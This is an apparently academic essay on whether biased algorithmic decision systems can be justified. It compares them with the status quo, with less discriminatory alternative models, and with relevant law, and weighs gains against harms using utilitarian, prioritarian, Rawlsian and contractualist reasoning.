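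Mayson's point does much less to help the defender show that the harm is acceptable, because most of the harm comes from what people do with a prediction. She wants courts to respond to most high-risk scores with support, such as housing, training or drug treatment, and to keep detention for acute threats. Suppose a program wrongly labels 20 of every 100 Black defendants high-risk, and 10 of every 100 white defendants. If courts jail the people it labels high-risk, Black defendants are needlessly jailed at twice the white rate, but if courts help those people find work, the same errors give some people help they didn't need.

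A federal court programme in Pennsylvania already takes this approach. It accepts people leaving prison who have a medium to high risk of violent reoffending, and the judge asks how the court can help them. But Mayson warns that police programmes that offer support but also threaten punishment have tended to neglect the support.

Disparities in scores also do harm when the scores are used to give help. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, describe a widely used program for assessing patients' health needs. Its designers measured need by the cost of care, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the program underestimated how much care they needed. When a high score brings help, people who are wrongly given a low score miss out on it. Lenders are also less able than courts to follow Mayson's advice, because refusing the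 loan is itself the harm, though they could sometimes offer a smaller loan.

Mayson mentions but does not pursue the more radical view that a state may not detain people because of a risk that society unjustly produced. On that view, even a perfectly accurate score could not justify detention. But most crime takes place within racial groups, so ignoring the risk could expose other disadvantaged people to it.

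### No worse off, but still wronged

The no-worse version of the argument uses the status quo baseline, which can show whether a system leaves someone worse off but not whether it treats her justly. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes this distinction between harms and wrongs from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Harming someone means setting back her interests, so that she is worse off than she would otherwise have been, while wronging her means treating her unjustly, in a way that is morally indefensible.

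Wronging someone and harming them can each happen without the other. In one of their examples, company A's hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because he belongs to a legally protected group. He dislikes company A, would have turned the job down, and gladly accepts an offer from company B. Company A has wronged him without harming him. A company that uses software to choose whom to lay off, and has good grounds for its choice, can harm an employee without wronging her.

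Now suppose an employer whose managers rejected every woman replaces those managers with a program that does the same. No woman is worse off than before, so the program harms nobody by the status quo baseline. But the employer still rejects each woman because of her sex, and the managers' past conduct does not make that just.

The managers could use the same excuse. If they and the program would each have rejected a woman, neither makes a difference to her on its own, and by this reasoning nobody has harmed her. Diberardino and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with Feinberg's definition of harm, which does not count an injury as a harm if it prevented a worse one.

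The distinction exposes a gap in the argument, but to show that a system wrongs anyone, critics still need to explain which treatment is unjust. Calling a wrong "morally indefensible" doesn't explain that. The injustice is easy to explain when a system rejects every woman, but harder when a screening tool misses more cases in one group because the disease looks different in that group. Diberardino and colleagues accept that a false result in cancer screening may harm a patient without wronging her, but they think it can wrong her if the screening was unjustified, for example because it went against the clinical evidence.

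In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination by software is bad when, and because, it causes harm. He doesn't think unequal error rates are bad in themselves, since a hospital could equalise them by misdiagnosing more patients in the better-served group, which would help nobody.

In one of Thomsen's examples, a hospital's program diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. He holds that the program harms the minority patients it misdiagnoses if developers could make it more accurate for minority patients without making it less accurate for majority patients. If nobody could improve its accuracy for minority patients, the program does not harm them in this way, because the mistakes were unavoidable. The alternatives he considers include human doctors and other versions of the program.

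Thomsen compares outcomes, but his account gives little support to the no-worse version because he asks whether the institution could have done better, not whether it used to do worse. On his account, an employer that could have used a program that judged women fairly harms the women it rejects, even if its managers would have rejected them too.

Some systems affect who loses but not how many people do. A university with 100 places will turn everyone else away whichever program ranks the applicants. Thomsen argues that one program can still cause more harm than another, because the same rejection can hurt a vulnerable person more, and because unequal treatment can stigmatise a whole group and damage its members' trust. People are often vulnerable because of earlier discrimination, so history matters on his account too, but only through its present effects.

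Thomsen could agree with Diberardino and colleagues about the applicant who took the job at company B, although their views seem to conflict. Diberardino and colleagues think company A treated the applicant unjustly even if nobody ever found out why it rejected him, in which case it is hard to identify any harm. Thomsen could accept this because company A discriminated directly, whereas his account is about indirect discrimination, and he allows that discrimination may be bad for reasons besides harm.

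His account is less convincing on what counts as unavoidable. Developers may be unable to improve on 95% because medical researchers spent decades collecting too few records from minority patients. The hospital can't avoid the resulting errors today, but the researchers could have prevented them.

### Sharing responsibility for structural injustice

The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term structural injustice for disadvantage that many institutions and practices produce together, even if none of them does anything wrong on its own. Lin and Chen retell Young's story of Sandy, a fictional mother who becomes homeless because rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs somewhere suitable for her children and within reach of her job. No landlord or official mistreats her, and each obstacle may seem acceptable by itself.

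Medical AI can disadvantage people in the same way. Lin and Chen report that American research funding per patient is 3.4 times as high for cystic fibrosis as for sickle cell anaemia. The two diseases are about equally severe, but cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. Developers need large sets of digital records, so they tend to work on diseases and populations for which these already exist. Most of the medical data they use for training comes from California, Massachusetts and New York, and one of the largest skin cancer databases contains disproportionately few images of dark skin. The resulting tools can work worst for the patients whom medicine already serves worst, even if nobody intends this.

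This weakens the reverse argument, in which a system's users blame society for its bias. Young held that social structures exist only "in action", because the actions of people and institutions keep them going. A hospital that blames society for its tool's bias is itself part of that society. Lin and Chen, following Young, conclude that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for it and should join with others to reform it. This responsibility doesn't depend on blame for particular acts, which is hard to assign when so many people contribute to a system.

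One objection is that shared responsibility gives a hospital little guidance on whether to accept a particular tool. Lin and Chen would have the hospital consider whether the tool reduces, reproduces or worsens existing imbalances of power. But version 3 of the screening tool improves group B's health and also widens the gap between the groups. Lin and Chen define AI bias partly as a worsening of existing inequalities, but that definition doesn't settle whether the hospital should base its decision on the health improvement or the wider gap.

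Lin and Chen partly meet this objection by recommending different actions to people in different positions, and they accept that in some areas it may be better not to use AI at all. On their account, a hospital that adopts version 3 for good reasons could not dismiss the 50 cases the tool still misses in B as society's fault, and it would have reason to work with other hospitals to collect the records that a better tool needs.

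## Is the choice only between the biased system and the status quo?

Critics object that the argument compares a system only with the status quo, when it should also be compared with the available alternatives. These might include a different model, a different thing to predict, or a measure that involves no prediction. For example, version 1 of the screening tool misses fewer cases than the doctors overall and no more in group B, but version 3 would catch ten more cases than version 1, all in group B. A hospital that could have version 3 and installs version 1 can't excuse those ten missed cases by pointing out that the doctors missed them too.

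### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Developers can nearly always build many models for the same prediction problem that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects the common assumption that each problem has one correct model, so that reducing a disparity must reduce accuracy.

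Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. The bank's developers could train either of two models on the same records:

| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Good borrowers refused | Loans that go bad | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 5 men, 15 women | 20 | 160 of 200 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 men, 10 women | 20 | 160 of 200 |

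The bank makes the same number of good and bad loans with either model, so it has no business reason to prefer model 1. The gap between men and women is the bank's choice, even if nobody there made it knowingly. Developers who compare models only on accuracy may never find out that model 2 would have closed the gap. However, model 2 refuses five more men who would have repaid.

Accuracy does limit how far developers can narrow the gap in approval rates. If 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay, a perfect model would approve ten more men than women. Closing that gap would take ten wrong decisions, which would leave the model 95% accurate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* For a bank that cares only about accuracy, their limit works out to 1 − *s*(*b*₁ − *b*₂), where *s* is the smaller group's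 share of the applicants and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, with *b*₁ the larger. For any model less accurate than that, some other set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap in approval rates.

Most real models fall well below the limit, so a bank can't defend a disparity by saying it is mathematically inevitable. But the proof covers every possible set of decisions, including some that a bank could make only if it already knew who would repay. Laufer and colleagues caution that a usable model without a gap may not exist or may be hard to find. A bank that searched properly and found no such model would still have a defence.

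Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, set a more realistic limit by considering only decisions that use the information the decision-maker has. They show that the best trade-offs between performance and fairness come from applying cutoffs to each person's estimated chance of success, with a different cutoff for each group. If a system falls short of these trade-offs, its owners could make it fairer without losing performance. But separate cutoffs for men and women may be illegal, and under some measures of fairness the best rule picks people who are less likely to succeed over those more likely to. So developers can't, or shouldn't, remove some disparities in practice that they could remove in theory.

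Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, but getting close to it doesn't have to. In one test on census records, they retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the same data and kept the version with the smallest disparity. On average, the disparity also shrank on records that weren't used to choose it, and the model remained as useful as before.

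The American lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model, and the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor then searched for alternatives by trying every combination of the model's inputs, and found several with smaller disparities. Their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's results. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". So even when someone finds an alternative, the two sides can still disagree about how close its accuracy must be to the original's to count as the same.

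### Changing what the program predicts

Comparing only models that predict the same thing can miss a larger improvement. Lin and Chen's example of a health-care program that underestimated Black patients' needs comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Hospitals used the program to choose patients for schemes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The researchers obtained the program's scores, medical records and costs of care for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large American hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the hospital's scheme.

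At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The program used cost as its measure of need and predicted cost about equally well for both races, so an audit of those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust of doctors and discrimination may all contribute to this gap.

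To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures measure the problem, and no model that the researchers built reached 46.5%. They also trained three new models, none of which used race, to see what a different target would achieve:

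| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The model that predicted illness was better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the hospital wants the scheme to do. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these schemes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower costs overall, and this favours predicting illness.

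The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and the new target reduced this gap by 84%.

Doctors corrected much less of the bias. They saw information about patients with high scores and decided whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. A hospital that compared only the program alone with the program plus its doctors would have seen little difference and missed the option that helped Black patients most.

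Developers can sometimes change what a model predicts without collecting new data. Black and colleagues cite research on American tax audits in which models had a smaller disparate effect when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated.

### Changing the outcome instead of predicting it

A bail program assumes that some defendants will miss court and predicts which ones. Officials in New York City also tried to get more people to turn up. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) studied people who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as disorderly conduct. About 40% of them missed their court date, and the court then issued a warrant for their arrest. The summons form gave the date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant only on the back.

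The city moved the date to the top of the form and put a warning about the warrant on the front in bold. Officers started using the new form at different times, so the researchers could compare people who got each officer's last old forms with people who got that officer's first new ones. The share who missed court fell from 47% with the old form to 40.8% with the new one. The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 23,243 people who had received the new form and given the police a phone number. Of those who got no text messages, 37.9% missed court, compared with 29.9% of those who got three reminders in the week before. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the new form and the reminders prevented at least 30,000 warrants in three years.

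The reminders didn't require predicting who would miss court, so nobody was wrongly flagged as likely to. They also seemed to help most in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, where they cut missed dates by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 elsewhere. But only about 11% of people had given a phone number, and people from neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to have given one. A measure that involves no prediction can therefore still reach some groups less than others.

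These results don't show that New York could do without bail decisions. Three in ten people still missed court after the reminders. People with a summons for a minor offence also don't usually face jail before their hearing, unlike the defendants in the bail study. But if reminders work for people facing more serious charges, judges could release more of them without an increase in missed court dates, whether or not the court also uses a program to rank them by risk.

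Lenders could similarly change what happens after a decision. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) models borrowers whose chance of repaying a future loan rises by *k* when they pay on time and falls by *ck* when they pay late. If *p* is a borrower's current chance of paying on time, the expected change is *k*[*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)]. When *k* is 5 percentage points and *c* is 1, someone with a 90% chance gains 4 points on average and someone with a 60% chance gains 1, so the gap between them grows even though the bank treats them alike. Halving the penalty for late payment raises these gains to 4.25 and 2 points. This helps the weaker borrower more, so the gap grows more slowly.

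Zhang and Hosoi prove that, under some conditions, no approval cutoff applied to everyone can narrow the gap between two groups without harming the better-off group. Under those conditions, a bank couldn't find a good alternative by changing only its cutoff, but softer penalties might be a good alternative. Someone would have to pay for the softer penalties, and a lender may be less willing to do that than a government.

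#### Narayanan's criticism of the fairness debate

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks researchers have neglected options like these. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Courts using it for pretrial detention would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants might still be unable to challenge their scores. He thinks the useful question is how to design the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its staff and appeals process. For example, employers could reach out to groups that seldom apply. Researchers have studied such changes much less eagerly than the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

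One neglected alternative is to spend the money for a predictive model on helping more people. Suppose a city has £100,000 for a support scheme that costs £1,000 a person. If it spends £20,000 on a model, it can help 80 people, and if 60% of them are in serious need, it reaches 48 people in serious need. Without the model, it can help 100 people, and it reaches 50 in serious need even if it chooses them by a simple rule that is right only half the time. Narayanan cites research showing that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving the prediction. With a larger budget, the model's fixed cost would take a smaller share, and the city could reach more people in serious need by using the model.

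Narayanan also cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, both the judges and the program in the New York bail study jailed far too many people, and which of them decides better matters less than how many people the city jails. Their conclusion depends on how well people can imagine jail or a violent crime, and Narayanan accepts that researchers using other methods may reach different answers.

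Narayanan's criticism applies to both sides of the argument. A defender who shows that a hiring program is less biased than recruiters, and a critic who shows that it is more biased, may both have failed to ask whether it can identify good workers at all. He describes a video-interview tool that gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. But he admits that it is hard to test whether fixing algorithms delays deeper reform, so his criticism is a reason to consider more options while still fixing algorithms.

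### The cost of waiting for something better

Defenders can reply that alternatives take money and time, and that people suffer under the old arrangement while they wait. Obermeyer himself did not want hospitals to give up on prediction. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes him as saying that "we really do need AI" to manage so much medical information.

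The screening example shows that this reply justifies only temporary use of a biased system, whereas the argument concludes that users may go on using it. Suppose the example's figures cover one year, and version 3 will take a year to build. If the hospital relies on its doctors until then, they will miss 100 more cases in group A than version 1 would, and group B will gain nothing from the delay. The hospital therefore has a good reason to use version 1 during that year, but no reason to stop work on version 3 or to keep version 1 once version 3 is ready. The reply is less persuasive for version 2, because group B would do worse in the meantime than with the doctors.

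Alternatives vary enormously in how much money and time they take. New York's new summons form cost no more to print than the old one. The search for a better Upstart model took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Black and colleagues think Upstart could have found an alternative sooner and more cheaply if it had looked for one while building the model. Developers already test many versions for accuracy, and adding a measure of disparity to those tests is often trivial.

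Black and colleagues would expect a company to spend more on searching for an alternative when the disparity is larger, and would not accept money already spent on the biased model as a reason to keep it. Anyone who defends a biased system because an alternative would cost too much should at least be able to state that cost. This defense is especially weak when a better system is already on sale, as it was for the British police.

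### How the law compares alternatives

British and American discrimination law both allow for this comparison. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination is lawful if the organisation can show that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The ICO notes in its guidance on AI that the Act applies whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. It gives the example of a bank whose model tends to give women lower credit scores, which may be lawful if the bank can justify using the model this way.

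Judges usually assess proportionality by asking whether the aim is important enough, whether the rule helps to achieve it, whether a less harmful measure could have achieved it without an unacceptable compromise, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. If the bank with two equally accurate lending models had chosen model 1, it would have trouble showing that no less harmful measure would have worked. Evidence that its loan officers used to be even more biased would not show this, though it might help the bank when a judge weighs benefits against harm.

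British public bodies also have an equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to AI in 2020, after Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The judges ruled against the force on several grounds, including that it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, but the judges held that commercial secrecy did not relieve the force of its duty. They also held that having officers check each match was not enough, because people make mistakes too when they identify faces.

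In *Bridges*, the force broke the law by not properly investigating whether the software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. A public body therefore can't defend a system by saying that no one has found a problem with it. But the duty only covers how public bodies make decisions, so a body that measures a disparity, considers it seriously and keeps the system may have complied. This makes *Bridges* more useful against officials who haven't looked for a bias, while the proportionality test is the better challenge to those who know about one.

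In the United States, the equivalent of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. A claim has three steps, as Black and colleagues explain, and they are broadly similar in employment, housing and credit:

1. The claimant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another feasible way to reach the same aim with a smaller disparity.

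None of these steps depends on whether the defendant's previous practice was worse. But a rejected applicant will find it difficult to identify an alternative, because applicants seldom have the lender's data or the money to train models. Black and colleagues therefore want courts to require defendants to show, at the second step, that they made a reasonable search for one. Some courts took a similar view in the early 1970s, before the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the claimant's task. Courts also disagree about whether the alternative must be equally effective and how much extra cost a defendant must accept.

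Laufer and colleagues warn that defendants are vulnerable to alternatives designed in hindsight. Once a bank has used its model, a claimant could write a rule that approves exactly the people in the bank's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first group and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. They therefore propose that an alternative should count only if a court could reasonably expect it to work on new applicants. They also point out that two models can look identical during development and differ only once in use. A bank that picked the worse one by chance may not deserve blame for its past use, but it has much less excuse for continuing to use it.

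In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate impact law, saying that it pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. Black and colleagues had answered a similar objection the year before, arguing that a developer who compares the racial effects of several models makes no decision about any individual because of race. Opponents can reply that choosing a model for its racial effects is still a choice based on race.

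Congress had written disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and the order could not repeal that, so workers could still bring their own cases. But federal agencies began to change the rules they controlled. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. New Jersey, however, adopted disparate impact rules under state law that same month, and they also cover automated decisions. Without federal enforcement, a rejected applicant has to rely more on her state's law and on her own ability to bring a case, which includes the expensive work of finding a better model.

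## Can gains to one group make up for harm to another?

Suppose the hospital can't find a better screening tool and has to choose between version 2 and its doctors. The doctors miss 200 people in group A and 60 in group B, while version 2 would miss 100 in A and 80 in B. The net-benefit version of the argument supports the tool only if finding 100 more patients in A makes up for missing 20 more in B. Moral philosophers and economists disagree about when a gain to some people can justify a loss to others, and some of their theories imply that the hospital should keep relying on its doctors.

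### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians think the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter who benefits. If a missed case does the same damage in both groups, version 2 prevents the damage of a net 80 missed cases, and a utilitarian would use it. Version 2 finds five more patients in A for every extra one it misses in B, so a utilitarian would reject it only if a miss in B did more than five times as much damage as a miss in A.

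Totals are a fairly dependable guide when a decision affects many people. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004), who is not a utilitarian, gives the example of a region with an expected 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. If the estimates are right, making belts compulsory will save about 100 lives a year, because luck evens out over so many journeys.

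Many economists use a related test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose each missed case costs the patient £10,000 in extra treatment and lost pay. Version 2 would then pass the test, because patients in A would gain £1 million and patients in B would lose £200,000. The winners could repay the losers in full and still be £800,000 better off.

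But a change can pass even if nobody pays compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. If the hospital fully compensated B's patients, version 2 would become a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Without the payment, some patients in B are worse off, because they can't pay for treatment with compensation they never received.

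Even a hospital that wanted to pay couldn't compensate a patient who dies, and it couldn't tell which of the 80 missed patients in B its doctors would have found. It might avoid the second problem by paying everyone in B before the screening for the extra risk. If it screens 20,000 people in B, £200,000 comes to £10 each.

Endörfer discusses a similar scheme for people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of an injury from falling aircraft parts that would take $500,000 to compensate. Paying everyone $0.50 in advance costs the same, on average, as paying $500,000 to each person who is hurt. But Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents had already compensated him. The same objection applies to the £10 scheme.

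### Giving more weight to the worse off

A smaller total benefit can be better if more of it goes to people who need it. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) starts from Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other would from the city, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb. Parfit distinguishes two reasons for choosing the city. One is that equality is good, and the other is that helping people matters more when they are worse off.

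Prioritarians hold that it matters more to benefit people the worse off they are, as McCarthy puts it in *The Priority View*. To apply this to the screening tool, let a miss in A count as 1 and a miss in B as *w*. The harm is then 200 + 60*w* with the doctors and 100 + 80*w* with version 2, so version 2 is worse only if *w* is greater than 5.

| Weight of a miss in B (*w*) | Doctors | Version 2 | Less harmful |
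|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 180 | Version 2 |
| 3 | 380 | 340 | Version 2 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| 8 | 680 | 740 | Doctors |

A weight above five is hard to defend in this case. Patients in A with an undetected disease are badly off too, and a prioritarian can't give them less weight just because they belong to A. The extra weight for B's patients would be justified only if they were far worse off in other ways, such as being poorer or having a shorter life expectancy.

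The weight needed to reverse the verdict also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If both groups had 200 cases, any weight above 1 would be enough. If A had 10,000 cases and B still had 200, *w* would have to exceed 50. The tool adds ten percentage points to the risk of a patient in B in both examples, but this theory gives her less protection the smaller her group is compared with A.

### Putting the worst-off group first

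Under a stricter rule, maximin, the best option is the one in which the worst-off group does best. Group B is worse off than group A whether the doctors or version 2 do the screening. The doctors find 70% of B's cases and version 2 would find 60%, so maximin rules out version 2 however many people in A would gain.

Computer scientists often call this rule Rawlsian, after the political philosopher John Rawls. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an egalitarian measure that counts only the gap between groups. The doctors do better than every version of the screening tool on the egalitarian measure, but version 3 does better than the doctors on the Rawlsian one, and version 1 does equally well. The choice of measure can also have a large effect on costs. In an example based on German credit records, a lender with separate cutoffs for each group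 could keep about 98% of its maximum expected profit while meeting the Rawlsian standard, but less than 75% if it closed the gap entirely.

Maximin rejects version 2 only if group B is treated as a single unit. If it is applied to individuals instead, the worst-off are the patients whose disease goes undetected, and there are some of these whichever method the hospital uses. Maximin then ranks the doctors and version 2 equally, and breaking the tie by the number of such patients favors version 2.

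#### The dispute over using Rawls

Rawls's difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the people with the least income and wealth. He proposed it for the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution, and not for software. In *Justice and AI Fairness*, Silva (2025) argues that researchers misuse the principle when they apply it to racial groups, to women or to the output of one program. He cites as examples Barsotti and Koçer, who look to Rawls for a solution to algorithmic bias, and Jørgensen and Søgaard, who criticise such uses of Rawls but still assume that his principle can cover race and gender.

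If Silva is right, group B has no special claim under the difference principle unless its members are also poor. He also argues that Rawls's theory is little help with individual cases of bias, because it describes a just society and the steps towards one. It could even permit leaving a particular form of sexism in place if removing it would set back progress towards that society. Silva prefers Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice, partly because Young values meetings in which people compare their experiences. At such a meeting, people who each thought they had been refused parole through bad luck might discover a pattern in a program's decisions.

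Iason Gabriel, whom Silva also cites, has argued that AI should count as part of the basic structure. This is more plausible for a system that decides benefit claims nationwide than for one hospital's screening tool. Even if he is right, his argument would answer only half of Silva's objection, because the difference principle would still be about income and wealth.

Silva's criticism is more persuasive about the difference principle than about Rawls's theory as a whole. Rawls also required fair equality of opportunity, and a hiring program that marks women down seems to violate that. Researchers can adopt maximin without relying on Rawls, but they need their own reasons to think that a small loss to B should outweigh any gain to A, however large.

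### Comparing one person's complaint with another's

Rawls's deeper objection to utilitarianism was that it ignores what he called the separateness of persons. Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache gets the benefit herself. But a patient in B whose disease goes undetected gains nothing when the tool finds someone else's. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that when two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels the sum of the two pains.

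This objection does not settle what the hospital should do. If nobody experiences the total benefit to A, the same is true of the total harm to B, so the hospital still needs a way to decide between individuals.

According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and each person may object only on her own behalf. In one of Endörfer's examples, killing one man would spare ten million people slight discomfort. On Scanlon's view, killing him is wrong because his complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs, and they can't add theirs together.

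The complaints about the screening tool are much closer in strength. If the hospital adopts version 2, the risk that it will miss a patient's disease falls from 20% to 10% in A and rises from 30% to 40% in B. A patient in A can object that keeping the doctors makes her risk ten percentage points higher than it would be with the tool, and a patient in B can object that adopting the tool raises hers by the same amount. If these complaints are equally strong, the hospital needs some other reason to choose one option over the other.

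The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a case with a similar tie. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Some contractualists would toss a coin. Scanlon replies that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that a coin toss would treat the other four as if they weren't there. This reasoning favours version 2, since 1,000 patients in A would gain and 200 in B would lose.

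But a patient in B started with the higher risk, which may make her complaint stronger. Parfit thought people have stronger claims the worse off they are, though he also wanted contractualists to let people combine their complaints. A contractualist who gave the worse off stronger claims but refused to combine complaints would have to reject version 2 even if A had a million patients.

That seems too rigid when the complaints are so similar. In an example based on Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, yet most people would probably think it worse to let the million suffer. Tomi Francis discusses a compromise called partial aggregation, in which many slightly smaller harms can outweigh a serious one but no number of trivial harms can. On this view, the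 complaints of patients in A are serious enough to be added together, and there are five times as many of these patients, so version 2 is probably the better choice. It would not be if patients in A gained only a shorter wait for their results.

Contractualists can also object to the way a burden arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive if 90% of people keep off it, and a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. Someone excluded by that rule could reasonably reject it because it disrespects her, even if her alternative would keep everyone off the grass. Patients in B could similarly object, whatever the numbers, if the hospital tolerated version 2's errors because it cared less about them. They could also object if the hospital kept version 2 after a tool like version 3 became available. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's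 argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a smaller one would bring a similar benefit.

### Judging risks before or after someone is harmed

The comparison of ten-point risks is based on patients' prospects before the screening, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. On the *ex post* view, the hospital should compare the complaints people would have after the expected harm had happened. A patient in B would then object that the tool missed a disease the doctors would have found, and a patient in A could make the reverse objection. Each has an undetected disease, so their complaints are about equally strong, and B's higher starting risk no longer makes its patients' complaints stronger. A contractualist who took this view and broke ties by the number of people affected would choose version 2.

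The *ex post* view is usually more restrictive. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million risk of injury. Before any plane takes off, each can complain only of a tiny risk, which matters less than a passenger's interest in travelling. But somebody will almost certainly be badly hurt, and that person's complaint is much stronger than a passenger's. Critics say the *ex post* view would therefore forbid much of ordinary life. Endörfer replies that it would allow flying if the injured received enough compensation.

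This difference matters for police face matching, where each person in the database has a small chance of being wrongly matched and arrested. A defender of the software can point to that small chance. On the *ex post* view, if such an arrest is foreseeable, the police must be able to justify the software to the person they would wrongly arrest.

Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view with an example that Rüger retells. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Someone who cared about only one of the children would choose the riskier vaccine for her. Frick thinks this is also the right choice for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. The person choosing can tell every family that the choice was best for their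 child. Scanlon had favoured the *ex post* view but later changed his position and credited Frick.

The hospital can't say the same to patients in B, because version 2 makes their prospects worse. It could if nobody knew which group they belonged to. The doctors miss 260 of all 1,200 cases, or 21.7%, and version 2 misses 180, or 15%. If membership of B depended on a gene that nobody had tested for, version 2 would be the better bet for every patient. Once everyone had been tested, it would be a worse bet for patients in B, although the tool would miss the same people.

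Rüger thinks ignorance should not make so much difference. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. The villain will shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and disfigure the people behind it. A contractualist who could see who was in the weak box would save that person. If the boxes were opaque, each hostage would have a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed if the villain shot at the weak box, so on Frick's view the person inside should die. One person would then lose her life to spare 25 others a much smaller injury, the kind of trade contractualists wanted to rule out.

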